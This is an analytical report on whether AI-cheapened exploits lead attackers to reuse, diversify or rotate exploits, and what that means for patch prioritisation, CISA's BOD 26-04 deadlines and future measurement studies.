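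Of the 495 vulnerabilities with a first known attack in the first half of 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years, according to VulnCheck. Attackers who were abandoning old vulnerabilities for new ones would have little reason to start exploiting these. Some of the attacks may have begun earlier without anyone noticing, but then the exploits would also have stayed in use longer than the records suggest.

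Evidence that attackers drop exploits sooner is much more limited. Neither VulnCheck's count nor Google's shows when attacks end. Honeypots still record attempts to exploit flaws from 2017, and the RondoDox botnet stopped using some exploits quickly but kept using others for weeks or months.

So far, attackers appear to be adding new exploits to old ones while still attacking their old targets. They will most likely start replacing exploits faster in software that updates itself, such as WordPress core, where an exploit can lose its targets within days. A mass attacker who wants to keep breaking into such software needs a steady supply of new exploits, which AI makes affordable. The same attacker has no such reason to replace exploits for routers and other devices that no longer receive patches, and could keep using one of those for ten years while replacing others every week.

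## What this means for deciding which patches come first

Attackers are adding new exploits while still using old ones, so defenders have more flaws to patch each year. Few organisations can patch them all promptly. An update may break other software, so someone has to test it first, and a hospital or factory can restart some machines only at certain times. Most organisations therefore need a rule for what to patch first, and any such rule relies on a guess about what attackers will do.

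### How long patching takes

Owners often take months to patch a flaw, even when attackers are already using it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for such flaws. The median for flaws with no known attacks was 107 days, only 20 days longer. The figures come from February 2026 data on flaws disclosed in the previous two years.

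If owners patch systems at a constant rate that reaches half of them in 87 days, the $50,000 exploit in the earlier example breaks even at about 15,500 systems instead of 24,000.

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations are falling further behind on patching. In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from CISA's KEV list, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Over the same period, the median number of these flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying the percentage by the median gives about four fully fixed flaws per organisation in both years. This rough calculation suggests that organisations did as much patching as before and fell behind because they had more to do.

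The median time to fix a flaw completely also rose in Verizon's data, from 32 days to 43. That median probably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed completely, about a quarter of the total, so the typical flaw may have stayed open on at least some machines for much longer.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching data, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. A company can patch most of its machines in nine days and still need weeks for the last few, so this median is consistent with Verizon's 43 days.

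The number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth may be because Qualys was monitoring more machines. Abbasi concludes that manual patching can't keep up and that organisations need automated patching, which Qualys sells. The data support the first claim better than the second, because they don't compare organisations that automated patching with those that didn't.

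### The people who write the fixes

An owner can't install a patch until someone has written it. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the main limit on security from finding flaws to fixing them. A software maker has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else, and release it. AI can help with several of these steps, but it doesn't give a project more people who know its code well enough to approve a change.

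Pesoli and colleagues' best example is Firefox. Anthropic sent its maker, Mozilla, 112 reports, of which about one in five (22) turned out to be security vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking each report would take between half an hour and two hours. At $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000.

Mozilla, which has paid staff and extensive automated testing, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers who would have to check bug reports at night or at weekends. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug bounty programmes, including curl's, to the backlog. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies searching open-source code should check their own findings and send a tested patch with each report. They would judge the results by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers'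 time.

All three researchers have ties to security companies, and they concede that there is little public data on maintainers' workload. Their argument is also mainly about the people who write patches rather than the owners who install them. More fixes may even lengthen the owners' queue, by an amount that depends on how software makers deliver them. A Firefox user gets hundreds of fixes in one update, while a company with 40 website plugins may have to test 40 separate updates. The number of updates is therefore a better estimate of an owner's work than the number of CVEs.

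### What each method assumes about attackers

Records of past attacks don't fit the assumption that attackers will use any flaw they can, and Allodi and colleagues argue against this model of an all-powerful attacker. Ranking flaws by CVSS score relies on that assumption, because it considers only the possible damage. Cheap exploits make the assumption somewhat more realistic, but an attacker still prefers a flaw in a program with three million users to one with the same CVSS score in a program with 300.

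A KEV list is useful to an organisation only if flaws attacked elsewhere are likely to be used against it too. So far this has been a good assumption. CyberScoop reports that CISA's list had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026, and that attackers had used 65% of them in the previous year. Newly listed flaws raise that share because most of them were attacked recently. But CISA added only about 330 entries between the end of 2025 and early December 2026. If it added entries at a similar pace the year before, new ones can account for only about a third of the recently attacked flaws.

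For CISA's list of exploited flaws to be useful, attackers must also keep using the same exploits long enough for owners to patch. Suppose CISA lists a flaw on the day attacks begin, and an owner patches it 43 days later. If attackers use the exploit for 800 days, the patch protects the owner for 95% of that time. If they use it for 60 days, it protects the owner for only 28%, and if they drop it after 30 days, the patch comes too late. Even an accurate list can therefore be nearly useless to an owner who patches slowly if attackers change exploits quickly.

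Diversification weakens a KEV list in a different way, because a flaw can go on the list only after somebody has been attacked. Nearly all the owners can learn from the first few victims when one exploit hits a million sites, but if a criminal uses a separate exploit on each group of 300 sites, the attack may be over before anyone reports it. Some organisations patch likely targets without waiting for a listing, but Abbasi found that this accounted for only 12.1% of cases in 2025, down from 16.6% the year before.

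EPSS is a statistical model trained on past attacks. It estimates which flaws attackers are likely to use, based on features such as the software affected and whether exploit code is public, so it can give a high score to a flaw that nobody has attacked yet. This depends on attackers' preferences staying fairly stable. If attackers change exploits every month but keep choosing similar flaws, EPSS may still work well. If they start attacking software they used to ignore, its estimates will probably be too low until it is trained on the new attacks. AI could also make public exploit code a weaker warning sign, because code now exists for thousands of flaws that nobody attacks.

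Patching internet-facing systems first requires the least knowledge of attackers' habits, because the owner has to assume only that attackers will try whatever they can reach. But attackers can get in by other routes. *Software Updates Strategies* examined targeted campaigns from 2008 to 2020. Of those that used a vulnerability, 122 involved spear phishing (messages written to deceive a particular victim), and only seven attacked a public-facing application. Attackers have recently favoured website software and network devices, and internet exposure is a much better guide to those targets.

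### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a method of choosing patches works:

coverage = attacked flaws that the organisation patches / all attacked flaws

efficiency = attacked flaws that the organisation patches / all flaws it patches

An organisation with low coverage has left many attacked flaws unpatched, and one with low efficiency has spent much of its patching time on flaws that nobody attacked.

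Suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws and can patch 100. Attackers use 14 of the 1,000, which matches VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4% for the first half of 2026. The organisation's rule for choosing patches covers 11 of the 14. If attackers then diversify and use 42 flaws, the same rule covers 15.

| | 14 flaws attacked | 42 flaws attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked flaws among the 100 patched | 11 | 15 |
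| Coverage | 79% | 36% |
| Efficiency | 11% | 15% |
| Attacked flaws left open | 3 | 27 |
| Attacked flaws expected in 100 random patches | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Efficiency improves even though the organisation is in much more danger, because when attackers exploit more flaws, any set of 100 patches will fix more of them. A security team that reported only its efficiency would appear to be improving, while the rule had fallen from about eight times as good as random patching to less than four times as good.

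To get back to 79% coverage, the organisation would have to patch 33 of the 42 attacked flaws, 18 more than it does now. If it couldn't tell which of the remaining 900 flaws attackers were using, it would have to patch about 600 of them to cover another 18 attacked flaws. A better rule for choosing patches would reduce that number, so prediction becomes more useful as attackers diversify.

However, coverage counts every attacked flaw equally, even though attacks are usually heavily concentrated on a few flaws. Suppose the original 14 flaws still receive 95% of all attacks, divided evenly, and the other 28 receive the remaining 5%. If the organisation still patches 11 of the original 14 and four of the new ones, its patches cover about 75% of attacks, only slightly less than before. A fall in coverage from 79% to 36% could therefore mean a large loss of protection or hardly any, depending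 on how attackers divide their attempts.

Attackers could also attack 42 flaws in a year through faster turnover, if they used 14 at a time and replaced them all every four months. Patching 600 extra flaws by the end of the year would then do little good, because attackers would already have stopped using most of the 42.

### CISA's new deadlines

CISA's most recent order to federal agencies combines several of these methods. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a binding operational directive, which means that agencies have to obey it. It sets deadlines according to four questions:

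- Can people outside the agency reach the system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems outsiders can reach. The deadlines below come from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, CERT/CC's guide to applying the directive.

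| Reachable from outside | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not on CISA's KEV list | Deadline if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
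| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

Past attacks still matter a great deal, because adding a flaw to the KEV list shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows. In the first row, agencies have three days whether or not anyone has attacked the flaw. That rule is the directive's best protection against diversification, because an agency doesn't have to wait for someone else to be attacked. Agencies can make time for this urgent work by leaving the least dangerous flaws until the next major upgrade.

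Three days is far less than the weeks or months that most organisations take to patch. Under the directive, agencies can gain time by taking a system off the internet, which extends the deadline for a flaw in the first row that isn't on the KEV list from three days to 60. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that agencies may use such measures to change their deadlines.

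The check for intruders is necessary because a patch doesn't remove someone who has already broken in. CISA's guidance recommends deciding within two hours of a KEV listing whether a flaw requires this check, and finishing a report within 72 hours. These checks will matter more if attackers increasingly use exploits in short campaigns, because more patches will arrive after the attack.

AI may also change the answer to the question about automation. An attack counts as automatable if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding targets to running the exploit. Google has found one AI system doing this with newly patched flaws. If CISA changed its label from "not automatable" to "automatable" for an exposed flaw that gives attackers total control, an agency would have three days to patch it instead of 14, even without a known attack. If CISA reclassified thousands of flaws, agencies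 would again have too many urgent patches and no way to choose among them.

The directive covers most civilian agencies in the executive branch, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It doesn't bind contractors directly, though agencies have to review their contracts. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. CISA (2026) also recommends the approach to other organisations. No results are available yet to show whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline or whether the four questions identify the right flaws.

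### Blocking an exploit instead of updating

A filter that blocks the one exploit in use helps owners who can't update. Allodi and colleagues suggest it may even be better than an available update, which also fixes flaws nobody is attacking and may break something the organisation needs.

This advice depends on replacement exploits being expensive. An attacker who buys a replacement for $25 recovers the $25 once a dozen systems have the filter but not the update. Having few machines doesn't make a company safe, because those dozen systems can be spread across all the organisations that rely on the same filter.

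The filter also has to block each replacement exploit soon after its release. Suppose a security company needs three days to recognise a new exploit. If attackers release one every 175 days, the median interval between exploits for the same platform on the Russian market that Allodi studied, systems protected only by the filter are exposed less than 2% of the time. If attackers release one every ten days, those systems are exposed 30% of the time. A mass attacker can reach a great many systems in three days, so even occasional exposure may be too risky for a valuable machine.

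A filter can still work after exploits become cheap, because the software version may have no other usable flaw, or the filter may recognise a whole family of exploits instead of one piece of code. A filter is also useful for a few days while the owner tests an update.

Allodi and colleagues also suggest making systems less alike, so that one exploit reaches fewer of them. Suppose 24,000 systems run the same version, just enough to justify a $50,000 exploit. If their owners split them evenly among four versions that each need a separate exploit, each exploit reaches only 6,000 systems and none is worth $50,000. But if each exploit costs $2,000, roughly what Anthropic spent on each Windows exploit, all four are worth building, so variety still adds to the attacker's work but no longer makes it unprofitable.

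### Installing fewer updates

*Software Updates Strategies* tested whether organisations that face targeted attackers need to install every update. It compared the release dates of updates with the dates of real campaigns by hacking groups, most of them well-resourced. It covered five widely used Windows programs, including Microsoft Office and Flash Player, from January 2008 to January 2020.

The study calculated how many of the recorded campaigns could have succeeded against organisations using different update strategies. One strategy was to install every new version, and another was to update only after someone had published a CVE for the installed version.

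| What the organisation installs | Delay | Updates over 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new version | None | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every new version | 1 month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only after a published CVE | 1 month | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every new version | 3 months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only after a published CVE | 3 months | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every new version | 7 months | 337 | 86–88% |
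| Only after a published CVE | 7 months | 44 | 85–86% |

The figures are ranges because the records give only the month of each event. The lower figure applies if the update came before an attack in the same month, and the higher one applies if it came after. Both apply only to an organisation that all the recorded campaigns target, so they aren't the chances that an average company will be hacked.

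With a one-month delay, updating only after a CVE was published was almost as safe as installing every update and took about an eighth of the work. The percentages match a sample of 72 campaigns, so the difference between 58% and 61% is only two campaigns. Waiting longer did much more harm than skipping updates that had no published CVE. Under the more favourable assumption, an organisation that installed everything after three months instead of one let in about ten more campaigns.

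Installing every update immediately was clearly the best strategy if the update came first. In the study, a one-month delay raised the odds of compromise 4.9 times, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 22% to 58%, or about 2.6 times. Paying for early information about flaws that were not yet public helped slightly with a one-month delay and not at all with a three-month delay, since a company that patches slowly can't make use of an early warning.

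Skipping updates would probably save much less work now. The strategy required only 44 updates because most new versions didn't fix a published flaw that affected the installed one. As AI helps researchers find and publish more flaws, more updates will fix at least one. If nine out of ten did, an organisation waiting for a CVE would skip only one update in ten. Waiting a month is also riskier when attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. The finding most likely to last is that installing important updates sooner helps more than installing every update late.

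### Advice that survives a change in attackers' habits

Some precautions work whether attackers reuse exploits, diversify or speed up turnover. Taking an unnecessary system off the internet protects it from all remote mass attacks, including future ones that use flaws nobody has found yet. Uninstalling unused plugins protects against attacks that use flaws in those plugins. Automatic updates also help, provided that a faulty update would do less harm than a break-in.

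Other advice is much more sensitive to what attackers do.

| Advice | Attackers reuse a few exploits | Attackers diversify | Attackers replace exploits sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch flaws on a KEV list first | Works well | Misses more attacked flaws | Works only for owners who patch quickly |
| Filter the exploit in use and postpone the update | Works well | Needs a filter for each program attackers add | Fails if replacements arrive faster than filters |
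| Leave little-used software until last | Works well | Fails | Works only while attackers stay with popular software |
| Stop working on old flaws | Fails | Fails if old exploits stay in use | Works once attackers have moved on |

Attackers clearly still exploit old flaws, so an organisation that moved its whole team to the newest CVEs because of reports about AI would leave open many of the flaws that attackers use most. Relying on a filter for months, however, is reasonable only if attackers use nothing but their old exploits.

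For now, known exploited flaws on internet-facing systems should still come first, whatever their age. Exposed flaws that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control should come next, even if nobody has reported an attack. The recent growth in attacks on website software is also a good reason not to leave obscure plugins until last. Automatic updates can handle many of those plugins, which frees people to test the updates that might break something important. Owners have to replace routers whose makers no longer issue patches.

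## What measurements would settle the question

Either diversification or faster turnover can triple the number of new exploits, as in the earlier example of an attacker who starts with four and keeps each for two years, so other measures are needed to distinguish them.

| | Continued reuse | Diversification | Faster turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits in use at once | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Time each stays in use | 2 years | 2 years | 8 months |
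| New exploits a year | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Effective number of exploits | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Time until half of repeat attacks use a new exploit | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months |

### How concentrated attacks are

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of attack traffic that the ten most-used exploits carry:

top-ten share = attempts with the ten most-used exploits / all attempts with an identified exploit

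This share doesn't show how attackers divide their attempts within the ten. The effective number of exploits does. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the exploits' shares of all attempts, the effective number is

1/(p₁² + p₂² + …)

If three exploits account for 50%, 30% and 20% of attempts, the effective number is 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. It would be exactly 3 if attackers used all three equally. Exploits that attackers hardly use add almost nothing to it. In the earlier example, attackers went from 10 exploits to 20 but still made 89% of their attempts with one favourite, so the effective number rises only from 1.23 to 1.26.

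F5 Labs' *Looking at the SmarterMail API Vulnerability CVE-2026-24423* (2026) lists the ten flaws on which its partner's sensors recorded the most attacks in February 2026. Two-thirds of the roughly 129,000 attempts targeted a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web software. The effective number of flaws among the ten was therefore 2.1, down from 2.3 for the same ten in January.

The result depends heavily on whether researchers count attack attempts or the internet addresses behind them, because a few busy scanners can make attacks look very concentrated. F5 (2024) recorded 2,320 attempts on the PHPUnit flaw in April 2024 and 75,933 in June, about 33 times as many, while the number of addresses rose less than fourfold, from 219 to 814.

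Counting addresses is also flawed, because one criminal may control thousands of hijacked machines. GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) describes a single password-guessing campaign that used 300,000 home internet addresses. GreyNoise's *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) ranked 2024 activity by address, and the PHPUnit flaw came only 17th. The effective number for the top 20 was about 13, although a few of the 20 were searches for exposed files rather than exploits. Counting each exploit at most once per target per day would limit the influence of both busy scanners and large networks of hijacked machines.

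### How soon attackers change exploits

Measuring exploit turnover requires data on pairs of attacks on the same machine. Researchers can look for the time gap between attacks at which half of the second attacks use a new exploit. In the Symantec records, that gap was about 800 days, but "new" meant only that the second attack used a different vulnerability from the first.

That definition mixes how quickly attackers replace exploits with how widely they spread attacks across them. The chance that two random attacks on the same day use the same exploit is the sum of the squares of each exploit's share of attacks, which equals one divided by the effective number of exploits. With four equally used exploits, 75% of same-day pairs use different ones, so the halfway point comes on the first day even if attackers never drop an exploit.

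A better definition is that an exploit is new if nobody had used it before the first attack. If attackers keep each exploit for two years and replace them at regular intervals, half of the exploits in use are less than 12 months old, however many there are. That is why the first two columns of the table have the same figure.

This measure can still mislead while attackers are adding exploits. If they go from four exploits to 12 in a month, two-thirds of their attacks soon use new exploits, although the four old ones are all still in use. So researchers also need to measure how long exploits stay in use. They could treat an exploit as retired once its use stays below 10% of its peak for 90 days. If an exploit is still in use when the study ends, they would record that it lasted at least until then, as medical researchers do with patients still alive at the end of a trial.

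Attacks on a single flaw can be tracked for years. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, from December 2021 to October 2025. It found that attacks continued long after the flaw was disclosed.

### Second exploits and adjusted prices

Another measure is how often a second exploit appears for the same software version. Researchers would calculate the share of versions with one exploit in use that get another, for a different flaw, within a year. Two flaws that work only in combination would count as one exploit. The study should also record whether defenders had a signature for the first exploit before the second appeared, since a second exploit is worth much more to attackers once defenders can detect the first.

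Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, may be an early exception to the pattern of one exploit per version. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit two separate Langflow flaws in the first half of 2026, and *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes two attackers who took different routes into Langflow. These cases would break the pattern only if both exploits worked on the same version.

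Forum prices need adjusting for what sellers offer. Suppose nine WordPress exploits cost $2,000 each one year and one Windows exploit costs $20,000, for an average of $3,800. The next year every price halves, but five of the ten exploits are for Windows. The average rises to $5,500. A regression can separate the two changes:

log(price) = effect of the year + effects of the exploit's features

The features would include the software, the access gained, exclusivity, reliability and the age of the flaw. The change in the year effect would then estimate how much the price of an otherwise identical exploit changed. Listings for access to companies' networks show why prices need this adjustment. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives an average base price of $113,275, but the victims' average revenue was supposedly more than $3.2 billion, so the same price would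 mean something very different if the victim were a small shop.

### What each answer predicts

The predictions below are changes from the years before AI could build working exploits.

| Measure | Continued reuse | Diversification | Faster turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten share | Steady | Falls | Steady, but the ten change more often |
| Effective number of exploits | Steady | Rises | Steady |
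| Time until half of repeat attacks use a new exploit | Steady | Falls while attackers add exploits, then recovers | Falls and stays low |
| How long exploits stay in use | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Second exploit for the same version | Rare | Rare if attackers spread to other software | Common once defenders block the first |
| Quality-adjusted forum prices | Little change | Fall, especially for little-used software | Fall, and drop faster as an exploit ages |

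Researchers should calculate these measures separately for each type of software, because an overall average could hide differences in how attackers respond. For example, attackers could use a wider variety of exploits against WordPress plugins, replace exploits faster against software that updates itself, and keep reusing old exploits against routers.

Prices are the weakest test, because both diversification and faster turnover could lower them. They might also stay high if sellers keep the savings.

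### Repeating the Symantec study

Allodi and colleagues published a guide for replicating their analysis of pairs. A new version would need several changes:

1. Choose a fixed group of machines with records from before and after AI could build exploits, and keep the same sensors on them.
2. Keep the raw traffic and search all of it again whenever a new signature becomes available. Otherwise a new exploit will seem to start on the day that analysts wrote its signature.
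3. Count each exploit once per machine per day, pair the attacks on each machine, and give every machine equal weight. Without equal weights, a machine with 1,000 attacks contributes 499,500 pairs and one with ten contributes 45.
4. Sort the pairs into four types: the same flaw, another flaw in the same version, another flaw in a different version, and a flaw in different software. The original comparison used only the first three, so it couldn't show attackers spreading to other programs.
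5. For each gap between attacks, include only machines with records at least that long. A machine with one year of data can't produce a pair two years apart.

The new study could also replace the coarse CVSS rating with a better measure of cost, such as Quantro Security's records of what it cost to prove known flaws with AI. Researchers could then test whether attackers prefer flaws that are cheaper to prove. The sample should include flaws that nobody attacked.

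### Who has the data

Tracking individual attackers would be difficult because they change IP addresses often. In the second half of 2025, GreyNoise had no earlier record of 52% of the IP addresses that tried to run code on its sensors. Tracking targets, as the Symantec study did, avoids this problem.

Honeypots are the easiest targets to monitor. GreyNoise has thousands of sensors in 75 countries, and researchers could use their records to estimate the effective number and lifespan of exploits. But a honeypot attracts only attacks on the software it imitates. Nobody updates it, either, so it may keep receiving old exploits that would fail on a real company's machines.

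The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation publishes a daily ranking of exploited flaws by number of attempts or source addresses. Its *Exploited vulnerabilities* page warns that the data cover only web-based attacks on servers, and that its labels don't apply to traffic recorded before a detection rule existed. The public dashboard shows the top 100 flaws and keeps at most two years of history, slightly less than the 800 days in the Symantec records. The *Dashboard overview* explains that the public figures are totals, so outsiders can't use them to pair attacks on one machine. Shadowserver could pair them itself if it keeps records for each sensor.

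GCVE's open database, *Sightings*, lists the flaws that Shadowserver saw attacked each day. Entries from January 2026 include flaws from 2016 to 2018. Researchers could use the daily records to estimate how long exploits stay in use, but not what share of attacks use each one.

Network telescopes monitor blocks of unused internet addresses. They can cover far more addresses than honeypots, according to *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026). But no real software runs at those addresses, so telescopes can't show whether an attack would have worked, and they miss attackers who first check that a target runs the right program.

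The security company CrowdSec collects reports from its users' own machines. These are production systems, which owners patch and attackers might make money from, and CrowdSec's *Introducing Live Exploit Tracker* puts their number at hundreds of thousands. If CrowdSec keeps a history for each system, it could repeat the pair analysis on servers. But its users' systems may be better protected than most, and it mainly publishes the number of attacking addresses.

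Large security companies probably have the best data for repeating the study. Cisco Talos has attack records similar to Symantec's. Cloudflare's *2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the company processes more than 20% of the world's internet traffic. But a service that blocks an attack before it reaches the customer often can't tell whether the attack would have worked. Outsiders also can't check the analysis unless the company shares its data, as Symantec did under a confidentiality agreement.

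None of these sources can detect every secret exploit or show what an attacker earned. The most useful study would run the same analysis on data from one company's customers and from a separate honeypot network. If both showed the same change, the change would be unlikely to come from a quirk of one set of sensors.

### Changes that could mislead

An increase in published CVEs can make attackers appear to use more exploits. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, notes that many WordPress plugin flaws never get a CVE. Flaws in heavily attacked products can also lack one. CrowdSec's *VulnTracking* describes a flaw in Netgear routers that went 11 years without a CVE and has drawn attacks from more than 50,000 addresses. A study that counts only CVEs would treat this flaw as new when it gets one. Researchers should label every exploit themselves, whether or not it has a CVE.

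Better detection can also make attacks appear to increase. GreyNoise added 573 detection labels in 2024 and moved to new sensors, which recorded three times as many addresses a day on average. It warns that the resulting jump doesn't mean attacks increased. Restarting a machine can create a false trend too. In the honeypot dataset that *Descriptor* (2026) presents, recurring rises and falls in recorded attacks matched scheduled shutdowns and restarts.

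Companies that track exploitation can also report different trends for the same period. Recorded Future (2026) counted 215 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier, while VulnCheck's much larger count rose by only about 14%. A trend that appears in only one company's count may reflect that company's sources.

Exploitation dates are even less reliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined the earliest evidence of exploitation for 3,756 vulnerabilities. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 dates came from first-hand detections. Of all 3,756 dates, 1,041 fell on days when someone added or imported a large backlog, such as the 287 flaws that CISA listed on the first day of its KEV list.

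In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, one data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. This mistake accounted for 40% of the dates. Correcting it reduced the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. The researchers could find the error because they had kept the source of every date, and they published their code and results so that others can check them.

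Evidence about recent flaws is still incomplete, so researchers should compare flaws at the same age. For example, they could compare flaws published in 2024 and 2026 using only evidence from the first 12 months after publication.

The hardest problem is that attacks often show no sign that AI was used. In January 2026, Ullrich found an odd request while looking for attacks on a newly patched flaw, and asked in a SANS diary whether it was a real attempt or "AI slop". Labelling attacks one by one would miss an unknown number of AI-written exploits, so researchers need to compare groups of flaws that AI affects differently.

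### Isolating the effect of AI

Researchers could compare attacks before and after the release of a capable open-weight model. A single release is weak evidence, because attackers may already have closed models and a major new flaw may appear in the same month. Researchers should therefore study several releases and repeat the comparison around dates with no release. If attacks jump by similar amounts around those dates, the releases probably aren't the cause.

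They could also compare software whose source code is public with software whose code is closed. Suppose the number of newly attacked flaws doubles from 40 to 80 a year in open-source software and rises from 40 to 56 in closed software. The relative change is

(80/40) / (56/40) ≈ 1.43

Open-source software would then have 43% more newly attacked flaws than if it had followed the trend in closed software. This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It understates the effect of AI if attackers also use AI on closed software, which they probably can, since Mythos Preview built Windows exploits without the source code. Defenders also search open-source code with AI and publish the flaws they find, so some of the extra attacks could come from more flaws being public.

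The cleanest test would use only flaws that were public, but not yet attacked, before a model's release. Researchers would check whether attackers then started using the flaws that AI can exploit cheaply more often than those it can't. Because all of the flaws were already known, new CVEs couldn't explain a rise in attacks.

Quantro's tests suggest how large such a study must be. Its AI reproduced 2,183 flaws and failed on 846. If attackers ordinarily began using 1% of each group in a year (an invented rate), they would use about 22 flaws from the first group and 8 from the second. A doubling in the first group might be just large enough to distinguish from chance, but a 20% rise would add only about four flaws, probably too few to distinguish. Researchers would also have to match the groups by popularity and type of software, because a flaw that AI can't reproduce may simply be in a product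 that few people can obtain.

### Results that would refute each answer

A rise in published CVEs or a shorter time to exploit would be consistent with all three answers. Researchers should choose a threshold for each measure before seeing the results, based on how much that measure varied before AI. A doubling or halving of the measure would be a reasonable starting threshold.

The prediction that attackers will keep reusing exploits would be wrong for a type of software if the effective number of exploits doubled and stayed at that level for a year, or if exploits stayed in use for half as long. The prediction that attackers will diversify would be wrong if exploits became much cheaper but the effective number and the range of attacked software stayed flat. The prediction of faster turnover would be wrong if old exploits stayed in use as long as before, no matter how quickly attackers added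 new ones.

The measures could also count against the fixed-cost explanation of reuse. If quality-adjusted exploit prices fell by 90% and attackers still ignored flaws that would give them many new targets, something other than high exploit costs would be holding them back.

If the comparison starts in July 2026, when an ordinary subscription was enough to build wp2shell, there will be a full year of data on concentration by July 2027. A shorter period could mislead, because one flaw like React2Shell can dominate the traffic for weeks. The data on second exploits will take until at least July 2028, because each version that gets its first exploit during that year needs another year of observation.

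If half of repeat attacks use new exploits after four months, the first signs of faster turnover could be visible by the end of 2026, although it would take longer to rule out a temporary burst of new exploits. Confirming that attackers still reuse exploits for as long as they used to will take much longer, because the first pairs of attacks 800 days apart won't be complete until September 2028.
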